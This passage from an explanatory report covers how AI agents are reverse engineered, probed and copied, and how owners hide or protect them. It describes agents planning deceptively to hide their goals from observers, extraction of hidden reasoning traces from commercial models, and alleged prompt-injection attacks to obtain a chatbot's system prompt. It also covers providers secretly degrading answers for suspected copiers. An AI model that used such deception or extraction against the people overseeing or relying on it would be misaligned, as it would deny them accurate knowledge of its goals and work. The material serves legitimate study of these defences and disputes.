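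Laboratory research shows that this is sometimes possible. The easiest case is a model stored in a readable file. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined phone apps that contain AI models and found that 41% did not protect them at all. They also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps with fairly simple methods. Phone apps are only a rough guide to weapons, whose designers have more reason to expect capture.

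If the files are unreadable, an analyst can measure the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while it runs the model. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovers weights this way from a Jetson Nano, an older module related to the V2U's. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) recovers the design of a network from Google's Edge TPU, another small AI chip, with 99.91% accuracy. The design includes the type and size of each layer but not the weights, so an analyst would still have to train the copy. Both teams worked with undamaged devices in a laboratory, whereas a captured drone may have crashed or burned.

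An army that recovered a model could do everything with it that a company can do with a downloaded one. It could run thousands of images through the model to learn which vehicles it recognises, at what range, and which camouflage prevents recognition. There seems to be no public record of an army doing this with a captured weapon. The results would stay useful only until the other side updated the model, which may take much less time than replacing the hardware.

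### Probing an autonomous system

A military can also provoke a system to see how it reacts. In February 1966, the United States flew a drone towards Soviet-made SA-2 missiles in North Vietnam. Before a missile destroyed it, the drone picked up and relayed the signals that guided the missile and triggered its warhead. This information helped engineers design equipment to warn and protect crewed aircraft. William Wagner recounts the mission in *Lightning Bugs and Other Reconnaissance Drones* (1982).

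A test of an American military robot shows how easily people can find gaps in what an AI system recognises. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes how engineers trained the robot for six days to detect approaching people, using a group of US Marines as examples. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot unnoticed, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed people who moved or looked different. The Marines had watched the training, an advantage that an enemy would lack.

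An observer may need only a few attempts to find the point at which a system reacts. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat intercepts any vessel that comes within a certain distance, and the observer knows only that this distance is less than 16 kilometres. If the observer sends a vessel to 8 kilometres and the boat reacts, the distance is between 8 and 16 kilometres. If the boat does not react, the distance is below 8. Each approach halves the range, so four are enough to find the distance to within a kilometre. This works only if the boat follows a fixed rule. If its response also depends on speed, weather or recent events, the observer needs many more approaches, and each one could start a confrontation.

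The aircraft described earlier, which varies its flight to infer a radar's priorities, is a subtler probe because the radar has to track targets anyway. A boat's crew would notice a vessel that kept approaching and turning away, and could change the rule the boat follows.

### Does knowing an adversary's systems make war less likely?

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, sets out a standard theory of why wars start. War harms both sides, so there should normally be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but they may fail to find it if they disagree about who would win.

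Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and a war would do each of them damage equal to 10% of the territory's value. Country A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the whole territory, so it will not accept less than 60%. Country B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so it will not give up more than 50%, and no settlement satisfies both. If each side understood the other's weapons well enough to agree that A's chance was 55%, any settlement that gave A between 45% and 65% would be better for both than a war.

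Knowing how an adversary's autonomous systems react could also prevent accidents. A navy that knew the distance at which an autonomous patrol boat intercepts ships could stay outside it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

The opposing argument is that the same knowledge can make attacking first tempting. Suppose both countries discover how to disable the other's air defences, but the method works only once and only as a surprise. Whichever attacks first now has a 75% chance of winning. If each country values its losses from war at 10% of the territory, each would need at least 65% of the territory to refrain from attacking, or 130% between them. With these losses, a peaceful division is possible only if the chance of winning by attacking first is 60% or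 less. Better information cannot solve this problem, because both sides already agree about the odds. Fearon describes it as a commitment problem, since neither side can credibly promise not to attack.

Which argument applies depends on what an observer learns. Knowing what triggers a system mostly helps to avoid accidents, while knowing how to disable it mostly helps an attacker. It is hard to learn one without the other. An observer who probes a patrol boat to find its interception distance also learns how to lure it out of position, and one who captured a drone's recognition model would learn both what the drone attacks and what it fails to detect. Observers are probably most tempted to exploit a weakness when it is severe and easy to repair, because they have to use it before the owner finds it.

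Owners who expect to be studied also have a reason to mislead. The US military already plans for "war reserve modes", settings for radars and other equipment that it keeps secret in peacetime so that an enemy cannot prepare for them. An observer who probes such a radar before a war therefore learns only its peacetime behaviour. An owner could go further and train an autonomous system to show a weakness it does not have, though this remains hypothetical. The purpose might be to waste an enemy's effort, but an enemy who believed in the weakness might start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

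## How owners can hide, disguise or protect their agents

An owner who expects others to study its agent has easier options than faking a weakness. It can change how the agent behaves, change what its answers contain, or try to catch the observers. Each option has drawbacks for the owner, and some also make the agent worse for honest customers.

### Choosing slightly worse actions

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a target's goal by assuming that its choices are close to the best ones for that goal. In inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, the target makes slightly worse choices, picked so that the observer's estimate is wrong or doubtful.

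Suppose a radar divides its time between two drones and its utility is $0.7 \ln t_1 + 0.3 \ln t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shares of time it gives them. Its best split is 70/30, so an observer who knows the general form of the utility can read the two weights from the split.

| Split the radar uses | Weights the observer infers | Cost to the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.7 and 0.3 | None |
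| 60/40 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2% |
| 50/50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8% |

The performance lost to a disguise equals the share of its total time that an undisguised radar would have to lose to do equally badly. Moving the observer's estimate by 10 points is equivalent to losing 2% of that time, and moving it by 20 points is equivalent to losing about four times as much. Small disguises reduce performance only slightly because, near the best split, shifting a little time from one drone to the other has little effect.

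Pattanayak and colleagues, one of whom worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, studied a radar under attack by an enemy that sends interference and watches the response. The enemy knows that the radar maximises the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise, but doesn't know the radar's budget, meaning the limits on the power it can use. The enemy solves inequalities much like Afriat's to find budgets that fit what it has observed. The true budget satisfies these inequalities by some margin, and an observer would normally trust an estimate with a larger margin more.

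The radar therefore departs from its limits by just enough to shrink that room. If $\gamma_k$ is its proper limit in round $k$ and $\tilde\gamma_k$ is the limit it actually uses, it solves

$$\min_{\tilde\gamma} \sum_k (\tilde\gamma_k - \gamma_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(\tilde\gamma) \le (1-\eta)\,\psi(\gamma).$$

Here $\psi$ is the room to spare in the tightest inequality and $\eta$ is the strength of the disguise. At $\eta = 0$ the radar behaves normally, and at $\eta = 1$ its true budget no longer passes the enemy's test with any room to spare. In a 100-round simulation, small departures from the limits were enough for a strong disguise, and the departure needed grew with $\eta$.

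The radar has to measure the interference to plan its response, and measurement errors can spoil the disguise. Pattanayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on this risk that shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. But a real radar may have hard power limits. The method also assumes that the enemy suspects nothing. In the two-drone example, an enemy who knew that the radar always moved 10 points towards an even split could reverse the shift.

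### Hiding a destination

An agent that plans deceptively tries to keep an observer from recognising its goal for as long as possible. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes some progress towards all of them.

They propose two ways to do this. In the first, called the ambiguity model, the agent estimates what an observer would believe. For each possible goal $i$, it adds up the reward $W_i$ that its moves so far would have wasted if $i$ were the real goal. If all the goals were equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for goal $i$ is proportional to $e^{-W_i}$. For example, a delivery robot might have two possible customers. Driving straight towards the first wastes nothing if that customer is the goal and 3 points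 if not, so the observer becomes 95% sure that the robot is going to the first customer. A road between the two that wastes 1 point either way leaves the observer at 50%.

The agent chooses only among moves that bring it closer to its real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It also drops decoy goals once they stop being plausible, because otherwise it would zigzag between them.

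In the second, the irrationality model, the agent gives some weight to moves that make little sense for any of the goals. Liu and colleagues tested both models on 40 route-planning maps and 10 Pac-Man mazes, using an algorithm as the observer. The table shows how far the true goal led the most likely wrong goal in the observer's estimate, averaged over the route.

| Agent | Lead of the true goal (percentage points) |
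|---|---|
| Honest | 24 |
| Ambiguity model | 16 |
| Irrationality model, lower weight | 13 |
| Irrationality model, higher weight | 1 |

The last agent hid its goal almost completely by this measure, but its route was sometimes more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguity model's routes were shorter than those of either irrational agent.

Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants' guesses were close to chance. Participants were less accurate than the algorithm even when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the best route being easier for an algorithm to calculate than for a person. Early in the route, participants also tended to think that honest agents were heading somewhere else, presumably because of the warning. Each participant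 was paid $4 whatever they guessed, so a military analyst might try harder.

In every test, the goal became clearer as the agent made more moves, and an observer who sees the agent arrive knows where it was going. The method therefore suits a single troop movement better than a delivery robot that makes the same trip every day.

### Hiding and inferring as one game

An observer who expects a disguise can try to see through it, and the agent can plan for that in turn. Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, models this interaction as a zero-sum game. In their main example, a network defender doesn't know the attacker's goal. The defender tries to lose as little as possible while it is still unsure, rather than to identify the goal for its own sake.

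If $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the attacker has goal $\theta$, and the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the updated probability is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(a \mid s,\theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

Suppose a defender initially considers an attacker equally likely to be after payment data or trying to sabotage machinery. If thieves target one server 80% of the time and saboteurs target it 20% of the time, an attempt on that server raises the probability of theft from 50% to 80%. If both targeted it half the time, an attempt would reveal nothing about the attacker's goal, but both would spend more effort on servers they did not want. The attacker's best strategy balances immediate progress toward its goal against the risk of revealing information that the defender can use in later rounds.

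A disguise calculated this way is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. The attacker therefore gets at least the value of the game even if the defender learns the strategy, as long as the goal stays secret.

In practice, the defender cannot calculate $b'$ because it doesn't know how often each kind of attacker chooses each action. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a second, "dual" game in which the defender keeps track of one number for each possible goal. In their simulated network, the resulting strategies did better than existing methods that infer an opponent's goal and then treat the answer as certain. However, the approach requires a complete list of possible goals and assumes that both sides see every action, and few real defenders meet either condition.

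### Making answers poor training data

These methods suit agents whose value lies in a plan or a preference. For a commercial language model, the main threat is a rival who trains on its answers, and the owner can't make the answers noticeably worse because customers pay for them. Anti-distillation methods try to produce answers that are still correct but are of little use for training another model.

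In antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the owner uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would help it learn. The teacher then becomes less likely to write those tokens. *The Distillation Game* shows that this approximates the best defence for a teacher that can depart only so far from its normal behaviour. Let $v(x,y)$ be how much a student would learn from answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The teacher should then release answers with probability

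$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger defence. But the student can respond by giving each answer a training weight proportional to $e^{\mu v(x,y)}$, where $\mu$ measures how selective it is.

Suppose a teacher has two equally likely answers to a question, a useful one with $v = 1$ and another with $v = 0$. With $\lambda = 2$, the useful answer appears 12% of the time instead of 50%. A student with $\mu = 2$ gives it enough extra weight to restore its influence to 50%. The defence still leaves the student with fewer useful answers to learn from, but it is much weaker than it looks.

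Earlier tests had assumed that the student model gave every answer equal weight. When the student could weight answers differently, its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose by roughly half, equivalent to going from 20% to 30%. A real copier could do even better by asking new questions.

The defences also take computing power. On school word problems, the leading method multiplied the teacher's generation time by about 2.9, and a simpler method from the same paper, which combines the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's, by about 1.6. The slower method's advantage shrank considerably against students that reweight.

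Anti-distillation defences worsen the reasoning that honest users see. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a model's final answers stay correct but the steps leading to them are spoiled. In an extreme case from *The Distillation Game*, a solution to a problem about a spaceship breaks off after one sentence and repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

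*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that obvious damage to traces also helps copiers, who can discard the bad traces or ask again. Its method targets only the sentences that most influence the model's answer. It consistently hindered four small student models while preserving the teachers' performance.

Another approach is to have a second language model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning, leaving the teacher itself unchanged. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, which is encouraging for owners because serious rivals would train strong ones. But accuracy measures only final answers. *The Distillation Game* found that this kind of rewriting could make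 the reasoning significantly worse, which matters to customers who read it to check the answer.

A copier can also try to undo a defence by paraphrasing the reasoning traces before training on them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that varies the style of the reasoning, and reports that paraphrasing the traces with DIPPER, a program from 2023, did not restore their value for training a student model. Rewriting them with a current language model would be a harder test of the defence.

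Most of this research measures how well small student models learn to solve problems like those in mathematics tests. It is less informative about coding agents, which were a main target of the campaigns against Claude. Much of what a rival wants from a coding agent is its sequence of searches, edits and tests, which the owner can't spoil without also spoiling the customer's work.

### Hiding the reasoning

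Providers can also withhold a model's reasoning and show only a summary, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their leading models. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, they do this to protect intellectual property and limit information leaks. A full trace is much better training material than an answer alone, and it may contain things the model left out of its reply, such as a user's private details or the dangerous part of a request it refused.

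A summary of a model's reasoning gives a copier less information than the full reasoning, but it can still help train a copy. *The Distillation Game* found that student models trained on commercial models' summaries still gained some ability. It also cites research in which a separate model learned to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could recover the hidden traces at all three providers. The researchers told the companies before publishing and proposed cryptographic and system-level protections. All three companies acknowledged the problem, and the researchers report that their attacks no longer work. The main fix was stricter checking, for example accepting a hidden trace only in its original conversation and with the model that produced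 it. The researchers still regard hidden reasoning as only "semi-hidden", because a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it.

Their work also showed that hidden traces can harm honest users. Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions, which can include these traces in encrypted form. In 315,320 such traces from 6,708 public sessions, the researchers found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys. The developers could not read the traces, so they could not remove the secrets. The only safe course is to delete hidden traces before sharing a record. Hiding traces also prevents outside researchers from seeing how a leading model reached its answer or whether it was reasoning about how to please a grader.

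### Altering answers for suspected copiers

A provider can alter answers only for accounts it suspects of copying its model, which spares most customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this in their September 2026 advisory to reduce what copiers gain. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to an answer, and variations in style. CyberInsider reports that the agencies also suggest sending suspicious requests to a weaker model in high-confidence cases.

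The agencies advise providers not to tell the account holder, because a copier who knew about the change could find a way around it. They want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider would first have to recognise them. SecureWorld notes that activity by a large corporate customer or someone running a benchmark can look very like a distillation campaign.

The harm from a mistake depends on the change. A different correct route to the same answer would barely affect an honest customer. Shallower reasoning or a weaker model could miss a bug in the customer's software that the normal model would have caught, and the customer would be paying full price without knowing the service was worse. An evaluator who received such answers could publish misleading results about the model. Now that the advisory is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer may wonder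 whether it was deliberate.

It is unclear how much this would hinder the copiers. The agencies report the companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. A change has to be subtle enough to pass those checks but harmful enough to limit what the student model learns. *Hiding in Plain Sight* suggests this may be possible, although it tested only small models.

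### Finding copiers among customers

A single request rarely identifies a copier. Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt it saw, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic could identify the copiers because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

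Providers therefore look for high volume in a few subjects, repetitive wording and links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The advisory also recommends comparing an account's usage with its type of subscription and watching for new accounts that reach their limits immediately. CyberInsider lists round-the-clock activity and accounts used from several network addresses as further warning signs. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It has also tightened identity checks for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often exploited.

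Copiers respond by hiding their requests among ordinary traffic. Anthropic found that one proxy service, which resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When a provider bans one account, a new one replaces it.

Even a good detector will wrongly flag many honest customers, because they vastly outnumber copiers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has 5 million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to copiers. Its first test, for volume and repetition, catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A second test, for links between accounts, catches 80% of the copiers' accounts that the first test flagged.

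| Accounts the provider flags | Copiers' accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are copiers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fail the first test | 18,000 | 49,800 | 27% |
| Those that fail both, if 0.5% of wrongly flagged accounts also fail the second | 14,400 | 249 | 98% |
| Those that fail both, if 20% of wrongly flagged accounts also fail the second | 14,400 | 9,960 | 59% |

With only the first test, almost three quarters of the flagged accounts are honest, so a provider that secretly gave every flagged account worse answers would be doing this to nearly 50,000 honest customers. Adding a second test helps enormously if honest accounts fail it only by coincidence, as in the middle row. The last row may be more realistic, because the things that make an honest customer look suspicious on one test often do so on the other. For example, a company that runs automated software checks from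 200 accounts on one credit card will send many repetitive requests from obviously linked accounts.

The provider can reduce the harm by matching its response to its confidence. After one failed test, it might ask for proof of identity, which an honest company can usually supply. It could reserve altering answers or closing accounts for cases with stronger evidence, such as request data that matches a rival's staff. Requiring stronger evidence also lets more copiers through. If an account must fail both tests, the provider misses 5,600 of the 20,000 accounts, compared with 2,000 for the first test alone.

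### Recognising a copy afterwards

An owner who failed to stop the copying may still be able to show that it happened. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into watermarking and fingerprinting. Watermarking plants a signal that the owner can later check for with a secret key, while fingerprinting relies on the model's natural characteristics. A watermark is stronger evidence, but the owner must add it before the copying starts. An owner can use fingerprinting at any time, but it gives only a probability that the model was copied.

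Ma and colleagues adapted their rewriting method to plant a watermark. The second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning traces to include a chosen association between a trigger and a target, and a student trained on them learns it. The owner later gives a suspect model the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. A few queries were enough to detect the watermark reliably, with essentially no false alarms, because repeated matches are unlikely to happen by chance. If a model without the watermark would produce the target 1% of the time, it would do so in three out of three independent attempts once in a million.

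Chen and colleagues' copies of game-playing agents had no watermark because the copies learned only from ordinary play, where the watermark never appeared. Ma and colleagues' watermark, by contrast, is in the text that the copier trains on.

However, they assume that the student learns from one teacher. The advisory describes companies collecting answers from a dozen or more models, which would dilute any one owner's mark. Copiers can also paraphrase the traces or train the watermark out of the student. A positive result shows only that the student learned from marked text. If customers had posted enough of that text online, the student could have picked up the watermark without its developer opening an account.

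Fingerprinting has the same limitation. Panfilov and colleagues found that when they started Kimi K3 off with part of a recovered trace from Claude Opus 4.8, its reasoning and answer shifted towards Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in the other models they tried, such as Inkling. This finding is consistent with the American agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, but it does not show how much of that output Moonshot used, which Claude model it came from or how the company obtained it.

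## What the law permits

An owner who can prove that a rival studied or copied its agent may still have no case, because much of this is legal. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which could include a system prompt or a model's weights. But someone who obtains a product lawfully is generally allowed to take it apart and learn its secrets.

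### The right to reverse engineer

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who acquires its trade secret by "improper means". The U.S. Code (2021) defines these to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook.

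Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* similarly makes it lawful to learn a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object". The product must be publicly available, or lawfully held by someone who has no "legally valid duty" to refrain from acquiring the secret.

One reason for these rules is that trade secret protection has no fixed term. A patent usually lasts 20 years, and in return the inventor has to publish how the invention works. If trade secret law banned reverse engineering, a company could keep an invention to itself indefinitely without publishing anything. Lawmakers also want firms to learn from each other's products. The US Supreme Court has called reverse engineering an "essential part of innovation", and the directive's preamble gives innovation and competition as reasons for not granting exclusive rights over secrets.

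These rules fit an online agent less well than a machine the buyer can take apart, because the customer never possesses the model. Every query runs on the owner's computers, under terms the owner wrote, and often through an account that requires identification. Most of the legal risk in studying an online agent comes from these conditions of access.

### Can a contract forbid it?

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering. A customer who reverse engineers a product anyway may have broken a contract, but has not necessarily used "improper means" to obtain a trade secret. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) cites *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), in which a federal court in California held that breaking terms of service does not make reverse engineering an improper means.

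Trade secret law gives an owner stronger remedies than contract law. Under contract law, the owner usually has to prove what the breach cost it, and can sue only someone who accepted the terms. A company that got a model's answers from a reseller, for example, may never have accepted the model owner's terms.

Courts also disagree about whether such a ban is enforceable. World Programming, a British firm, bought a licence for a statistics program made by SAS Institute, studied how it behaved, and wrote its own program to do the same things without seeing SAS's source code. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to learn the ideas behind it. In 2017 a US appeals court held that World Programming had broken its licence, and upheld a judgment of about $79 million that also covered fraud and unfair trade practices. But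 in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), another US appeals court had refused to enforce a ban on taking a program apart, because the ban conflicted with federal copyright law.

The European ruling concerned someone who had a copy of the program, so it may not help a customer who only queries an agent online. The trade secrets directive is also unclear, because its preamble allows reverse engineering "except when otherwise contractually agreed" but adds that national laws may limit such agreements.

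Training a model on a rival's answers is even harder to classify. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law asked whether DeepSeek, if it had used ChatGPT's output to develop a competing model, would have been lawfully reverse engineering or violating trade secret law. An answer is hard to call secret when the owner has sold it to a customer, and American copyright law requires a human author, so the owner probably has no copyright in most of what its model writes. The owner's best claim may therefore be breach of contract, plus fraud if the customer lied to open accounts. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say the shortage of alternatives is one reason AI companies still bring trade secret suits.

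### Unauthorised access and technical barriers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has been given. Courts have read it narrowly in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that collecting publicly available data was not access "without authorization".

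On August 4, 2026, the same court applied the law to an AI agent for the first time, in a case that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity in advance that its agents were not welcome, but the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It lifted an order that had kept the assistant off the site.

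The decision does not give observers a general right to probe other companies' systems. A firm that sent test queries from its own servers could not use Perplexity's argument. The judges wrote that they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service.

Anyone who sues under the CFAA must usually show at least $5,000 in losses. It is unclear whether the cost of finding and blocking a rival's accounts counts toward that amount if the rival's questions do no damage to the service. *Van Buren* described the law as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. But the Tenth Circuit took a broader view in *Moxie v. Nielsen*, according to *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*. The plaintiffs were pest-control companies that accused a competitor of bribing their staff for password-protected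 sales data.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file, which asks automated programs to stay away from parts of a website, did not break this rule (Sookman, 2025, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, as Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*.

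An instruction telling a model not to reveal its system prompt may be a weak legal barrier. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that US anti-circumvention law does not prevent researchers from using adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. That opinion concerned safety research and does not bind courts, but a competitor could use the same reasoning. Someone who decrypts a protected model file on a device they bought has a weaker defence because the law expressly counts decryption as circumvention, though it makes some exceptions, including for security testing.

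### The OpenEvidence suits

A series of lawsuits looked likely to settle whether rivals may extract an AI agent's instructions by prompting it. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot that is free for healthcare professionals and offers the public limited access. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie.

In its suit against Pathway, a rival, OpenEvidence alleged that the defendants had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, messages meant to manipulate the model, to take its secrets and build a "copycat" platform. It said Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). In June it sued two more rivals, Veracity Health and Doximity, an online network for doctors. It accused Doximity's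 engineers of posing as doctors to manipulate its chatbot, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*.

Pathway denied taking anything. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it argued that the case rested on one 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. It said Mullie had registered under his own name and, as a Canadian doctor, did not have the American provider number the site asked for. It also accused OpenEvidence of the same conduct, saying OpenEvidence's technical lead had opened a Pathway account by claiming to be a physician.

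Pathway's legal arguments show how many obstacles an owner faces in a case like this:

| OpenEvidence's claim | Pathway's reply |
|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | OpenEvidence never identified what in its prompt was secret, and described only attempts to get it |
| Unauthorised computer access | Anyone could use the chatbot without logging in |
| Breach of the terms of use | The site never asked unregistered visitors to accept the terms |
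| Circumvention of technical protection | Mullie used an ordinary account and typed ordinary messages |

Some of these replies are stronger than others. A company does have to identify its secret, but it can normally do so in a filing sealed from the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a court prohibit "threatened" misappropriation, so a failed attempt may still be covered. If the site had asked Mullie to accept its terms when he registered, it would not help him that unregistered visitors never accepted them.

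No court ruled on these arguments. Doximity bought Pathway in the summer of 2025, and in October OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health shortly afterwards (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

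Doximity accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Doximity filed counterclaims for false advertising, defamation and breach of Massachusetts consumer protection law.

On October 29, 2025, OpenEvidence revised its complaint, adding Pathway as a defendant and dropping the trade secret claim. It therefore no longer had to prove that its prompt was a secret or that anyone had obtained it. Doximity (2026) describes in its annual report how the judge ruled on the remaining claims on January 22, 2026:

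| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence: unauthorised access under the CFAA | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: breach of contract | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: unjust enrichment | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: trespass to chattels (interfering with its property, here its computer system) | Dismissed |
| Doximity: all its counterclaims | Could proceed |
| Pathway: false advertising and breach of consumer protection law | Dismissed |

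At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could amount to a breach of the law. The judge found OpenEvidence's access and contract claims plausible but did not decide whether they were right. The case went no further because OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

No court has decided whether OpenEvidence's system prompt was a trade secret, whether getting a chatbot to repeat its prompt counts as reverse engineering, or whether using a false provider number makes access unauthorised. No court has found that the rivals posed as doctors or obtained any of the prompt's instructions.

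Trade secret law applies more easily when a rival gets secrets through an employee, because employees normally owe their employer a duty of secrecy. The owner still needs evidence against the rival. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets or knew that the engineer might have done so (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

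### A copied model in China

A Chinese court has protected a model without treating it as a trade secret. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against the owner of the camera app B612. Both apps offered an effect that made users look like cartoon characters. The court found that the models behind the two effects were highly similar in structure and parameters, and held that B612's owner had competed unfairly by using the results of Douyin's investment.

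The court relied on a general clause in China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law that requires businesses to act in good faith. A clause this broad could in principle cover other kinds of copying. But the dispute was about the model itself, so the judgment does not settle whether a company may train its own model on a rival model's answers.

### Watching a rival's agent in a public market

Trade secret law in both the United States and the EU permits someone to work out a competitor's pricing rule from public prices, as Eisen did with the two booksellers, because observing public information is a lawful way to learn a secret.

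Collecting the prices automatically is riskier, because the marketplace's terms may forbid it. After hiQ's success against LinkedIn under the CFAA, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The two sides then agreed to a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Using the knowledge can also be illegal, even if acquiring it was legal. The FTC's case over Project Nessie, for example, concerns price increases that Amazon allegedly based on its predictions about rivals.

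### Querying an agent under a false name

A company that lies about its identity to open an account has probably broken the provider's terms. Whether it has also acquired a trade secret by misrepresentation may depend on what it gained by lying.

Suppose a travel company uses a false name and an employee's private email address to question a rival's booking agent, which anyone may use. This hides the company's interest, but an ordinary customer could have asked the same questions and received the same answers. The rival would struggle to show that the answers contained a secret, or that the company learned it because of the lie.

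If the agent serves only doctors and the company enters a real doctor's licence number, the lie gets the company past a restriction meant to exclude it. That is much closer to the misrepresentation that American law describes, and it also makes a claim of unauthorised access more plausible. In the EU, Article 4 of the directive forbids acquiring a secret through conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could cover this case too.

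A mixed system like OpenEvidence's is harder to judge. If the public version of a chatbot would have given the same answers, a false credential may have made no difference, but a court could still treat it as evidence of dishonesty. Even an auditor who uses a false name to avoid special treatment from a provider faces the same uncertainty.

### Examining a captured device in wartime

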